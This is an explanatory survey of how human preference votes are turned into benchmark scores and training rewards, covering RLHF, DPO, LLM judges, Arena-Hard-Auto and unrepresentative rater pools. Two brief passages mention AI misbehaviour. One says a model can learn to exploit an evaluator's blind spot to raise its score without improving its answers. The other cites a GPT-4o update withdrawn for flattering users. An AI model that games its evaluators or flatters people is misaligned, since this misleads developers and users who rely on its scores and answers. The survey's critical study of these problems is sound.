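# Aligning language models to human preferences when evaluators are untrusted and preferences are unrepresentative

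## How human preferences become a benchmark score

A large language model (LLM) learns to write fluently by predicting the next word across a large body of text. That training alone does not make it follow instructions or tell the truth, so developers train it further on judgements about which of two responses is better. They call this aligning the model to human preferences. They also use such judgements to rank finished models, and the scores appear on public leaderboards and in papers on new training methods.

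One weakness of these judgements is that they come from a fairly small group of people that rarely resembles everyone whose preferences ought to count. Another is that more and more of them come from other language models, which cost far less than people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) say that using language models as judges is the dominant way to evaluate language models.

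### From a vote to a number

Most preference data starts with a pairwise comparison. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor types a prompt and reads two answers side by side, from models the site has picked. The visitor then votes for "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad", and only afterward learns the models' names, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. A rater is anyone who compares or scores responses, whether a volunteer like this visitor or a paid contractor. Developers like comparisons partly because choosing the better of two answers usually takes less skill than writing a good one.

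A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. The usual way to turn one into the other is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each item a single score and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards use this method to give each language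 model a single score, while in training it is used to score individual responses.

One score per item is a strong assumption, because no set of scores can reproduce the votes if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula also has no term for who voted, so two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences produce the same scores as one group that cannot tell the answers apart.

### Training on the votes

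The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

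On those pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it puts out one number per response. Training lowers this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over. It is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong.

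In the last stage the language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes a response to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the policy $\pi$, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without it, the policy can drift towards responses unlike any the reward model learned from, where a higher score may no longer mean a better answer (overoptimisation). No person rates anything at this stage. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here had no human labels, and the reward model, rather than the contractors, scored the responses.

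The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the output of a version with a hundredth of the parameters to GPT-3's. In a test that split the contractors into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a group they weren't trained on 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another about as often, 72.6% of the time, so a reward model could not have learned much more from them.

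Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

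The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

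Each DPO training step makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler code and steadier training because it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. DPO still fits the same formula to the same comparisons, so a fault in the preference data passes directly into the policy.

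### Replacing the rater with a model

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to do a human rater's job. It may compare two responses, grade a single response, or grade a response against a reference answer. Developers use judges to produce training data and to score finished models, and they give the judge a written rubric instead of the instructions they would give contractors.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiment that made language models acceptable as judges. Six models answered 80 questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. GPT-4, one of the six models, also judged them. On the first turn of each conversation, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the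 figures fell to 66% and 63%. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

"As good as another human" was a fair headline, but it has been applied more broadly than the experiment supports. Dropping the ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs, which a leaderboard is meant to separate, to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Norman and colleagues calculate that 85% raw agreement on this data corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zheng and colleagues also showed raters GPT-4's reasoning in cases where they had disagreed with it. The raters found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The experiment doesn't show whether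 GPT-4 had noticed things they had missed or they gave way to a fluent explanation.

Five benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

- MT-Bench is the set of 80 two-turn questions from the 2023 experiment, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay, with GPT-4 as the usual judge.
- Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' blind votes, of which it had over 240,000 when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described it and more than 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).
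- AlpacaEval has an LLM judge compare a model's answers with a baseline model's on about 800 prompts, and its second version, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, uses a regression to take out the advantage of longer answers.
- RewardBench tests reward models: each item in *RewardBench* (2024) is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and the successor by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), *RewardBench 2*, has new human-written prompts on which models score about 20 points lower.
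- JudgeBench, from *JudgeBench* (2024), tests LLM judges on pairs of responses whose labels rest on objective correctness instead of taste.

### Arena-Hard-Auto, step by step

A sixth benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, illustrates every step from prompt to published score. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a cheap substitute for Chatbot Arena. The models in its first version are now old, but its procedure is unusually well documented.

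Arena-Hard consists of 500 prompts, most of them technical problems, selected from 200,000 that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. Its developers removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then used software to sort the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The developers discarded low-scoring prompts and topics, chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

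The model under test answers all 500 prompts, and a judge, GPT-4-Turbo by default, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge sees the two answers labelled A and B. Under the rubric, the judge must first write its own answer, then correct any mistakes in the two answers and weigh how helpful, relevant and concise they are. It then gives one of five verdicts: A or B is significantly better, A or B is slightly better, or the two tie. LLM judges tend to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt (position bias), so every comparison runs twice with the answers swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model.

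When the verdicts are aggregated, a "significantly better" verdict counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one, as *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) points out. This weighting can matter a good deal. Suppose a model is judged slightly better in 600 of 1,000 comparisons and significantly worse in the other 400 (invented numbers). It has won 60% of the comparisons, but its weighted share is 600 out of 1,800, or 33%. A Bradley–Terry regression on the weighted verdicts gives every model a coefficient, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between that coefficient and the baseline's into a win rate against the baseline. The baseline scores exactly 50% by construction. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scored 60.4%, which corresponds to a coefficient about 0.42 higher than the baseline's.

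The last step is to compute an error bar for each score. A new set of judgments is drawn at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and every score is recomputed. This is done 100 times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of a model's scores is its bootstrap confidence interval. For Claude 3 Opus, the interval extended up to 2.5 points on either side of the score.

Such an interval shows how much the score would vary across similar sets of judgments. It doesn't cover the effect of anything held fixed during the resampling, most importantly the judge. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the post that introduced the benchmark, Yi-34B-Chat scores 23.1%, give or take two points, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 46.6% with Claude 3 Opus, a difference about ten times the interval's margin. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum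 and colleagues (2024) kept a single judge and varied the other parts of the procedure. They found that the baseline model and the judge's instructions affected the results most, while replacing the hard prompts with questions from non-technical internet forums hardly changed the ranking.

The case for trusting Arena-Hard-Auto is that its rankings closely match Chatbot Arena's. The two correlated at 98.6% after both were adjusted for response length and formatting, and testing cost about $20 per model. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. In either version, the correlation can show only that the judge ranks models much as visitors to one website do.

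### Four win rates and three gaps

Those visitors may not be the right people to match. Ouyang and colleagues raised this question about their own work, writing that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of the contractors who voted, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they pointed out that OpenAI's customers did not represent everyone language models affect.

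Their list suggests a way to break a score into parts. When two models, A and B, respond to the same set of prompts, A's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response is judged better. The same responses can give four different win rates, depending on whether the better response is decided by the LLM judge, the raters (the people who voted), the target population, or the alignment target. The target population is the people whose preferences are supposed to count, most of whom have not been asked. The alignment target is whatever the benchmark claims to measure, stated as a group's preferences or as a standard such as accuracy. The numbers below are invented.

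| Who or what decides | A's win rate over B | Gap to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge ($W_J$) | 64% | 6 points |
| Raters ($W_R$) | 58% | 10.5 points |
| Target population ($W_P$) | 47.5% | 2.5 points |
| Stated alignment target ($W_T$) | 45% | |

The error in the published score is the distance from the top row to the bottom one, and it splits exactly into the three gaps:

$$W_J-W_T=(W_J-W_R)+(W_R-W_P)+(W_P-W_T)$$

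$W_R$ and $W_P$ each appear on the right-hand side once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. In the example, 6 + 10.5 + 2.5 = 19 points. The three differences are the judge gap, between the judge and the raters; the representation gap, between the raters and the population; and the target gap, between what the population prefers and what the benchmark is meant to measure.

In this example, the raters prefer A but the population prefers B, because the mix of groups among the raters differs from the mix in the population. A judge that reproduced the raters' votes perfectly would still report 58% for A and pick the wrong model. Better judges can close the judge gap, but not the 10.5-point gap between the raters and the population.

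Retraining the judge to match the raters can even increase the total error, because the two gaps can have opposite signs. Suppose the judge had given A 52% and the raters 58%. The judge gap of −6 points would partly cancel the raters' gap of 13, leaving a total error of 7. Retraining the judge to match the raters would raise the total error to 13.

The 2023 agreement figures apply only to the judge gap. If a judge and the raters agree on 85% of comparisons, their win rates can differ by at most 15 points. At the 70% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for closely matched models, the limit is 30 points, enough to reverse most contests between such models. Similar win rates do not imply high agreement, however. If a judge and a rater each prefer A 58% of the time but their preferences are independent, they agree on only 51% of comparisons.

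The target gap is zero by definition when a benchmark is presented only as a measure of what the population prefers. A gap appears when the benchmark is presented as a measure of how well responses meet a standard, such as accuracy, because people can prefer a reassuring answer to an accurate one. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same contractor could reasonably vote for different responses under these two standards.

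The sum holds only if all four win rates use the same prompts, the same responses and the same treatment of ties. If the benchmark score gives heavy wins triple weight, as in Arena-Hard-Auto, the raters' win rate has to use the same weighting before one is subtracted from the other. If the prompts differ from what the population would ask, the score has a further error that none of the three gaps includes.

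### Untrusted and unrepresentative

An evaluator, human or machine, can be untrustworthy in several ways. A careless one votes without reading the answers. A biased one consistently favours answers for irrelevant reasons, such as being longer or appearing on the left. A self-interested one gains from a particular result, such as a developer whose own model is being compared. An exploitable one may be honest and diligent but have a blind spot that a model can learn to exploit, raising its score without improving its answers.

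Raters who read every word and vote exactly as they feel can still be unrepresentative, meaning that their preferences, taken together, differ from those of the target population. Both problems can affect the same 58%. If a fifth of the votes were coin flips and the careful voters preferred A 60% of the time, the recorded figure would also be 58%, so the measured representation gap includes some carelessness as well as the difference between groups.

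More data fixes very little of this. Extra votes average out the random variation from coin-flip votes, but the coin-flip votes still pull the result towards 50%. Extra votes also don't reduce a consistent bias. A million more votes from the same kind of visitor would shrink the interval around 58% almost to nothing without moving the estimate any closer to 47.5%.

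## Whose preferences are collected

A representation gap exists when the people who give feedback on a model's responses have different preferences from the people who don't. Most preference data comes from paid contractors, volunteers on public websites and users who press a feedback button, and each source draws a different group of people.

Anthropic's early contractors are among the best documented. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their values and data, the company mainly hired US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the most prolific. About 68% were White, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH ("helpful and harmless"), the public dataset that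 came out of this work, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

Outsiders know much less about the raters behind current models. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped describing their raters' backgrounds or training. In its statement for Claude 3, quoted in *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic lists the raters' tasks and says that "several data work platforms" handle the hiring.

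Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out that a large and changing public judges the same fixed models over many months, so one model's record can mix the preferences of different groups of voters. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that volunteers on a similar site run by the French government skew towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that publicity through educational and institutional networks reinforces this skew. Visitors to such sites may also type short prompts to test a model, whereas ordinary users would be trying to get something done.

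Feedback buttons reach ordinary users during ordinary tasks, but most people can ignore them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, uses the standard measure, the percentage of rated interactions that got a thumbs up. This measure leaves out unrated conversations, and people who press a button may be unusually pleased or annoyed. OpenAI used button presses as a training signal in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

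### What raters' profiles reveal

None of this would matter much if everyone preferred the same answers. To find out, researchers need datasets that record who each rater is.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early large-scale attempt to collect preferences from a varied group of people. It covers 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. Each person filled in a survey and then talked to language models about topics they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the person scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

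The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is surely noise, since random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models. Participants also asked about different things. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. So when a leaderboard's voters write their own prompts, the mix of voters affects both the prompts and the votes.

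Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels, drawn from the US sample, that each chose one model for everybody by average rating, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels picked worse models more often, and panels of 100 men served the whole sample less well than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White participants served the whole sample better than representative ones but left non-White participants worse off. When US participants saw the most popular model beside up to three others, it came first only 45% of the time.

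The newer HUMAINE project has a much larger pool from fewer countries. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK across 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each person talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns before voting. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

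All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to varied raters and so has an interest in this result. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. After the team adjusted the votes to match the census, the overall winner, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that language models' responses cover a narrower range of values than people prefer, a problem that better recruiting of evaluators can't solve. The polling company YouGov supplied nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had written three of the four to express different values, so one might lean traditional, one secular,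 and one in between. In every country, people's choices covered the whole range. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all of the English answers were secular and centred on self-expression. These answers matched only 41% of the human preference scores. A GPT-4o judge classified the answers, having correctly classified 80% to 91% of the hand-labelled responses.

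That sameness limits what raters can express, because even a perfectly representative group can't choose an answer it isn't shown. Developers usually collect preferences by showing people a few answers drawn at random from one or more models. In this test, a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time, and one that put economic and physical security first 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

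Models fine-tuned on these more varied sets also did better, beating their originals on the intended value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, against roughly half with ordinary sets. That experiment used a GPT-4o judge in place of human raters, so it shows what models can learn from such data, not what real minorities would have taught them. The team used the same method to collect votes from real people for its Community Alignment dataset, in which 66% of the comparisons are not in English.

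| Dataset | Raters | Where they come from | Size | Balanced part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (2022) | 115 | US | 169,352 comparisons | None |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | 27,172 comparisons | 473 people in the US and UK |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 233,319 comparisons | 2,215 people across all five countries |
| HUMAINE (2026) | 23,404 | US and UK | 119,890 judgments on five questions | 22 groups of similar size |

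### Three models of a rater's role

Whether unrepresentative raters are a problem depends on why the developer asked them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. A developer could have any of these reasons for asking raters whether a joke is too offensive for an assistant to tell.

In the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any answer they disagree with. The designers should therefore hire people who reproduce their judgement, and test them against answers the designers have labelled. The InstructGPT contractors, who worked from the researchers' written instructions, fit this role fairly well. Under this model, the raters don't need to resemble the public. But a score built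 on their votes measures agreement with the company, so presenting it as what people in general prefer would be misleading.

In the evidence model, a rater's answer is a reason to believe something. If the question is factual, such as whether the joke repeats a false claim about a real person, the raters' knowledge matters, and a few specialists may do better than a representative sample of laypeople. If the question is whether the community finds the joke offensive, the raters are like poll respondents and should be representative, or at least good at judging what others think.

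Under the authority model, Coyne compares raters to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when the developer thinks they are wrong. He doesn't think a lone contractor has this authority, but a group might if its members were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer had consented to the arrangement. Representation is then part of what entitles the raters to decide, as well as a way to make an estimate accurate.

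Disagreement between raters also means different things in these roles. If raters are tracking the designers' view or a fact, high agreement is a good sign. In a poll or a legislature, agreement doesn't measure quality, because the people represented really do disagree. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public preference datasets that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to error.

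Developers rarely state which role they want evaluators to play. Coyne advises them to split the task into separate qualities and choose a role for each. A benchmark could then use specialists to check facts and a representative panel to judge offensiveness, instead of asking one pool of contractors which answer is better overall.

### Reweighting the votes

When the aim is to learn what a population prefers, pollsters have a standard repair for a lopsided sample. Suppose 80% of the raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. Group A prefers model X in 65% of comparisons and group B in 30%. The raw win rate is

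$$0.80\times 65\%+0.20\times 30\%=58\%$$

If the target population is split evenly between the groups, the same preferences give

$$0.50\times 65\%+0.50\times 30\%=47.5\%$$

This method, called poststratification, averages the groups' observed win rates, weighting each group by its share of the population instead of its share of the sample. Model X now loses instead of winning, because each vote from group A counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a vote and each vote from group B counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 votes.

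The correction makes the result somewhat less precise because it now relies more heavily on fewer people. With 1,000 independent votes, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3.1 points to 3.6, which is a reasonable tradeoff. But if only 20 of those votes had come from group B, the margin would be about 10 points either way, too wide to tell which model the population prefers.

Petrova and colleagues build the reweighting into a version of the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model a general score plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, and weights the adjustments by census shares. To avoid extreme estimates for small groups, the method pulls the adjustments towards the average unless the votes support a difference. This makes the ranking more stable, but it can understate how much a small group's preferences differ from the average. Because the method adds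 the adjustments together, it also can't represent a preference specific to a combination of groups, such as older Black voters.

Reweighting also assumes that the members of a group who voted resemble those who didn't, and it can make the estimate worse when they differ. Suppose that group B's raters, who prefer X 30% of the time, are all keen AI users. Keen users make up a quarter of the group, and the other three quarters prefer X 60% of the time. Group B's true figure is then 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 60% = 52.5%, and the whole population's is 58.75%. The raw estimate of 58% was nearly right, but the reweighted estimate is more than 11 points too low.

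Real raters select themselves on traits of this kind, such as enthusiasm for chatbots, which no census measures. Paying raters doesn't remove this self-selection, since those in PRISM and HUMAINE had all signed up to do online tasks through the same company. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the PRISM sample still leans White, Western and educated.

Measuring more traits would help, but the groups soon become too small. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) uses two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education, which makes 144 combinations, but its data has about six ratings per text. The paper never combines more than two traits, because narrower groups would contain too few raters.

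Members of a demographic group don't all share one opinion. In an example from the same data, four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was. The two averages were identical, but the men's ratings were close together while the women's spanned the whole scale. This variation doesn't bias a population average as long as the raters are drawn randomly from their group, but a group's average may describe few of its members. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work in which people's past ratings predicted their later ratings better than demographic labels did.

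When a language model simulates people's survey answers, weighting demographic groups by population can be less accurate than weighting them equally. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used public statistics to build demographic groups for each country. They had a language model write several viewpoints for each group and predict how someone with each viewpoint would answer a survey question. They then compared the combined predictions with real survey results for 28,763 country-question pairs. Equal weights came closer to the real answers with all four language models they tried.

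The distance fell only slightly, from 0.275 to 0.267 with one model and from 0.2884 to 0.2869 with another, on a measure where zero is a perfect match. The team found that its predictions were less accurate for the groups with more weight, so population weights magnified the mistakes. The weights were also rough, since they treated age, religion and the other traits as independent of one another. A third scheme that favoured small groups did about as well as equal weighting, but this adds little evidence, because its formula gives nearly equal weights when there are many groups. The finding is a reason for caution about simulated voters, but it doesn't justify dropping population weights when real members of each group have voted.

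### Which people a judge agrees with

An LLM judge can also represent some groups of people better than others. Developers usually validate a judge by its average agreement with a pool of raters, which can hide poor agreement with some of them. If a judge agrees with group A on 85% of comparisons and with group B on 60%, its average agreement is 80% in a pool that is 80% group A, but would be 72.5% in a population split evenly between the two groups. Rater pools can also be narrow. For example, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 judges with three expert raters per item, all from a North American pool.

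The most detailed evidence of a difference comes from Occhipinti and colleagues, who tested 23 models with downloadable weights as judges. The models rated the politeness of emails, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the five ratings with the distribution of ratings from each group. When the prompt named no group, the models were generally closest to White raters and to raters with a college degree, and equally close to men and women. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models trained only to predict text were 0.089 more similar to White raters than to Black raters. The difference was 0.047 for models also trained to follow instructions, which are the usual kind of judge.

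Telling the instruction-trained models which group to imitate when judging made their ratings match those of several groups less well. A prompt to answer as a Black rater moved their ratings further from those of actual Black raters, most of all on offensiveness. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly at the average, but the prompt to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype of each group.

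*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found smaller differences between demographic groups. The probability that a model agreed with a rater stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. Models agreed more with majority groups on some datasets and more with minorities on others. The choice of model, the prompt and the difficulty of the task predicted agreement better than demographics did. The two studies measure different things, which may explain part of the conflict. A model can agree with individual raters from two groups equally often and still match the distribution of one group's opinions better. Both studies examine the labelling of texts, and neither tests judges that compare two chatbot answers.

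A third study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is too small to settle the matter. Six female and six male graduate students rated 150 items. Six LLM judges agreed more with the women on a scale of 0 to 10 and slightly more with the men on scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 100. Because the difference changed direction with the scale, it is weak evidence of a lasting bias. For now, the safest reading is that subgroup differences exist in some tasks and that developers have to measure them for each judge and use.

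### Quick votes and considered values

Even if a developer recruits exactly the right people, their votes may poorly reflect what they care about. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) draws on psychological research in which people who judge quickly rely on obvious cues such as fluency, while people who reflect first can consider consequences and longer-term goals. People who vote seconds after reading an answer also can't yet know whether its advice worked.

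Participants in HUMAINE called a tie only 10% of the time when asked which of two models was better overall, but 65% of the time when asked which was better on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal these qualities, or that the models hardly differed on them. In either case, most of the overall votes that picked a winner can't have been based on a clear difference in trustworthiness.

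People's own descriptions of what they want also contain more information than a vote. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of the participants asked for any other value. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and on request, which a choice between two answers can't record. However, the instructions averaged only 40 words, and two people who coded a sample of them agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49), so they aren't a definitive account of anyone's values either.

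Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that preferences are the right target at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) begins from the point that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out why. People form their preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty, and without those reasons a system can't determine how a preference should extend to a new case. Someone might vote for a medical answer because it is accurate or because its tone is soothing, and a model trained on that vote could learn either quality.

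Zhi-Xuan and colleagues next argue that some values have no common scale. Someone may have to choose between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. A reward model gives each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or score them equally. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, which makes it unclear which ones a system should satisfy. Finally, rational choice theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so it can't rule out a preference for harming somebody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards.

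The best reply is that these arguments count more against hasty preferences than against preferences in general. Developers could aim for what people would want if they were, in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own words, "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) has a version of this called reflective endorsement, meaning the degree to which a person, looking back, supports what happened. The alternative proposal also depends on preferences. If the people affected are to negotiate the standards for an assistant, what they will accept on reflection determines the result, and somebody must still choose who takes part.

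The reply answers the complaint about snap judgements, and it partly answers the complaint about change over time by giving the later view priority. But it doesn't help the person choosing between freedom and security, who may reflect for years and still be unable to rank them. It also relies on people to report what they value, which they do imperfectly. When participants in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) ranked what made them want an AI's help, they put urgency first, although it had almost no relation to their actual choices. The strongest predictor was the effort a task required, which they considered only moderately important.

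A later judgment has another weakness, because the AI system may have influenced the person making it. Someone who has used a flattering assistant for a year might sincerely endorse the flattery. Votes can still be useful evidence about considered values, but a benchmark that claims to measure those values would need to ask some of its raters again after they had experienced the effects of the answers and had time to think.

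## How conflicting preferences are combined into one reward

The same dataset can contain votes from people who disagree even after careful thought. Developers usually fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, which gives each response a single reward. The fit settles every disagreement by a particular rule, which can favour a response that leaves people worse off on average than an available alternative.

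### What the fitted reward measures

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the fitted reward combines preferences by Borda count, ordering responses by the share of comparisons they win. In an election, Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower, which produces the same order.

The reason is visible in the fitting itself. If every pair of responses comes up equally often, the best fit is the one where each response's predicted wins match its actual wins:

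$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b P(a\succ b)$$

Here $P(a\succ b)$ is the share of votes that $a$ gets against $b$. The left side rises with $r(a)$, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. With only two responses, the rule is a majority vote.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as that of a "mythical user", the single person whose preferences would best explain everyone's votes. Such a person may not exist. For example, if 60% of people always pick x and 40% always pick y, the mythical user picks x 60% of the time, even though every real person always makes the same choice.

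To show the harm this can do, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns from their votes to leave it out. This benefits most users slightly but deprives the rest of information they need to afford college.

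The winner can also be a response that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The last third value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries average 1.33 each and the medium one averages 1, but the medium one wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of them and gets the highest reward.

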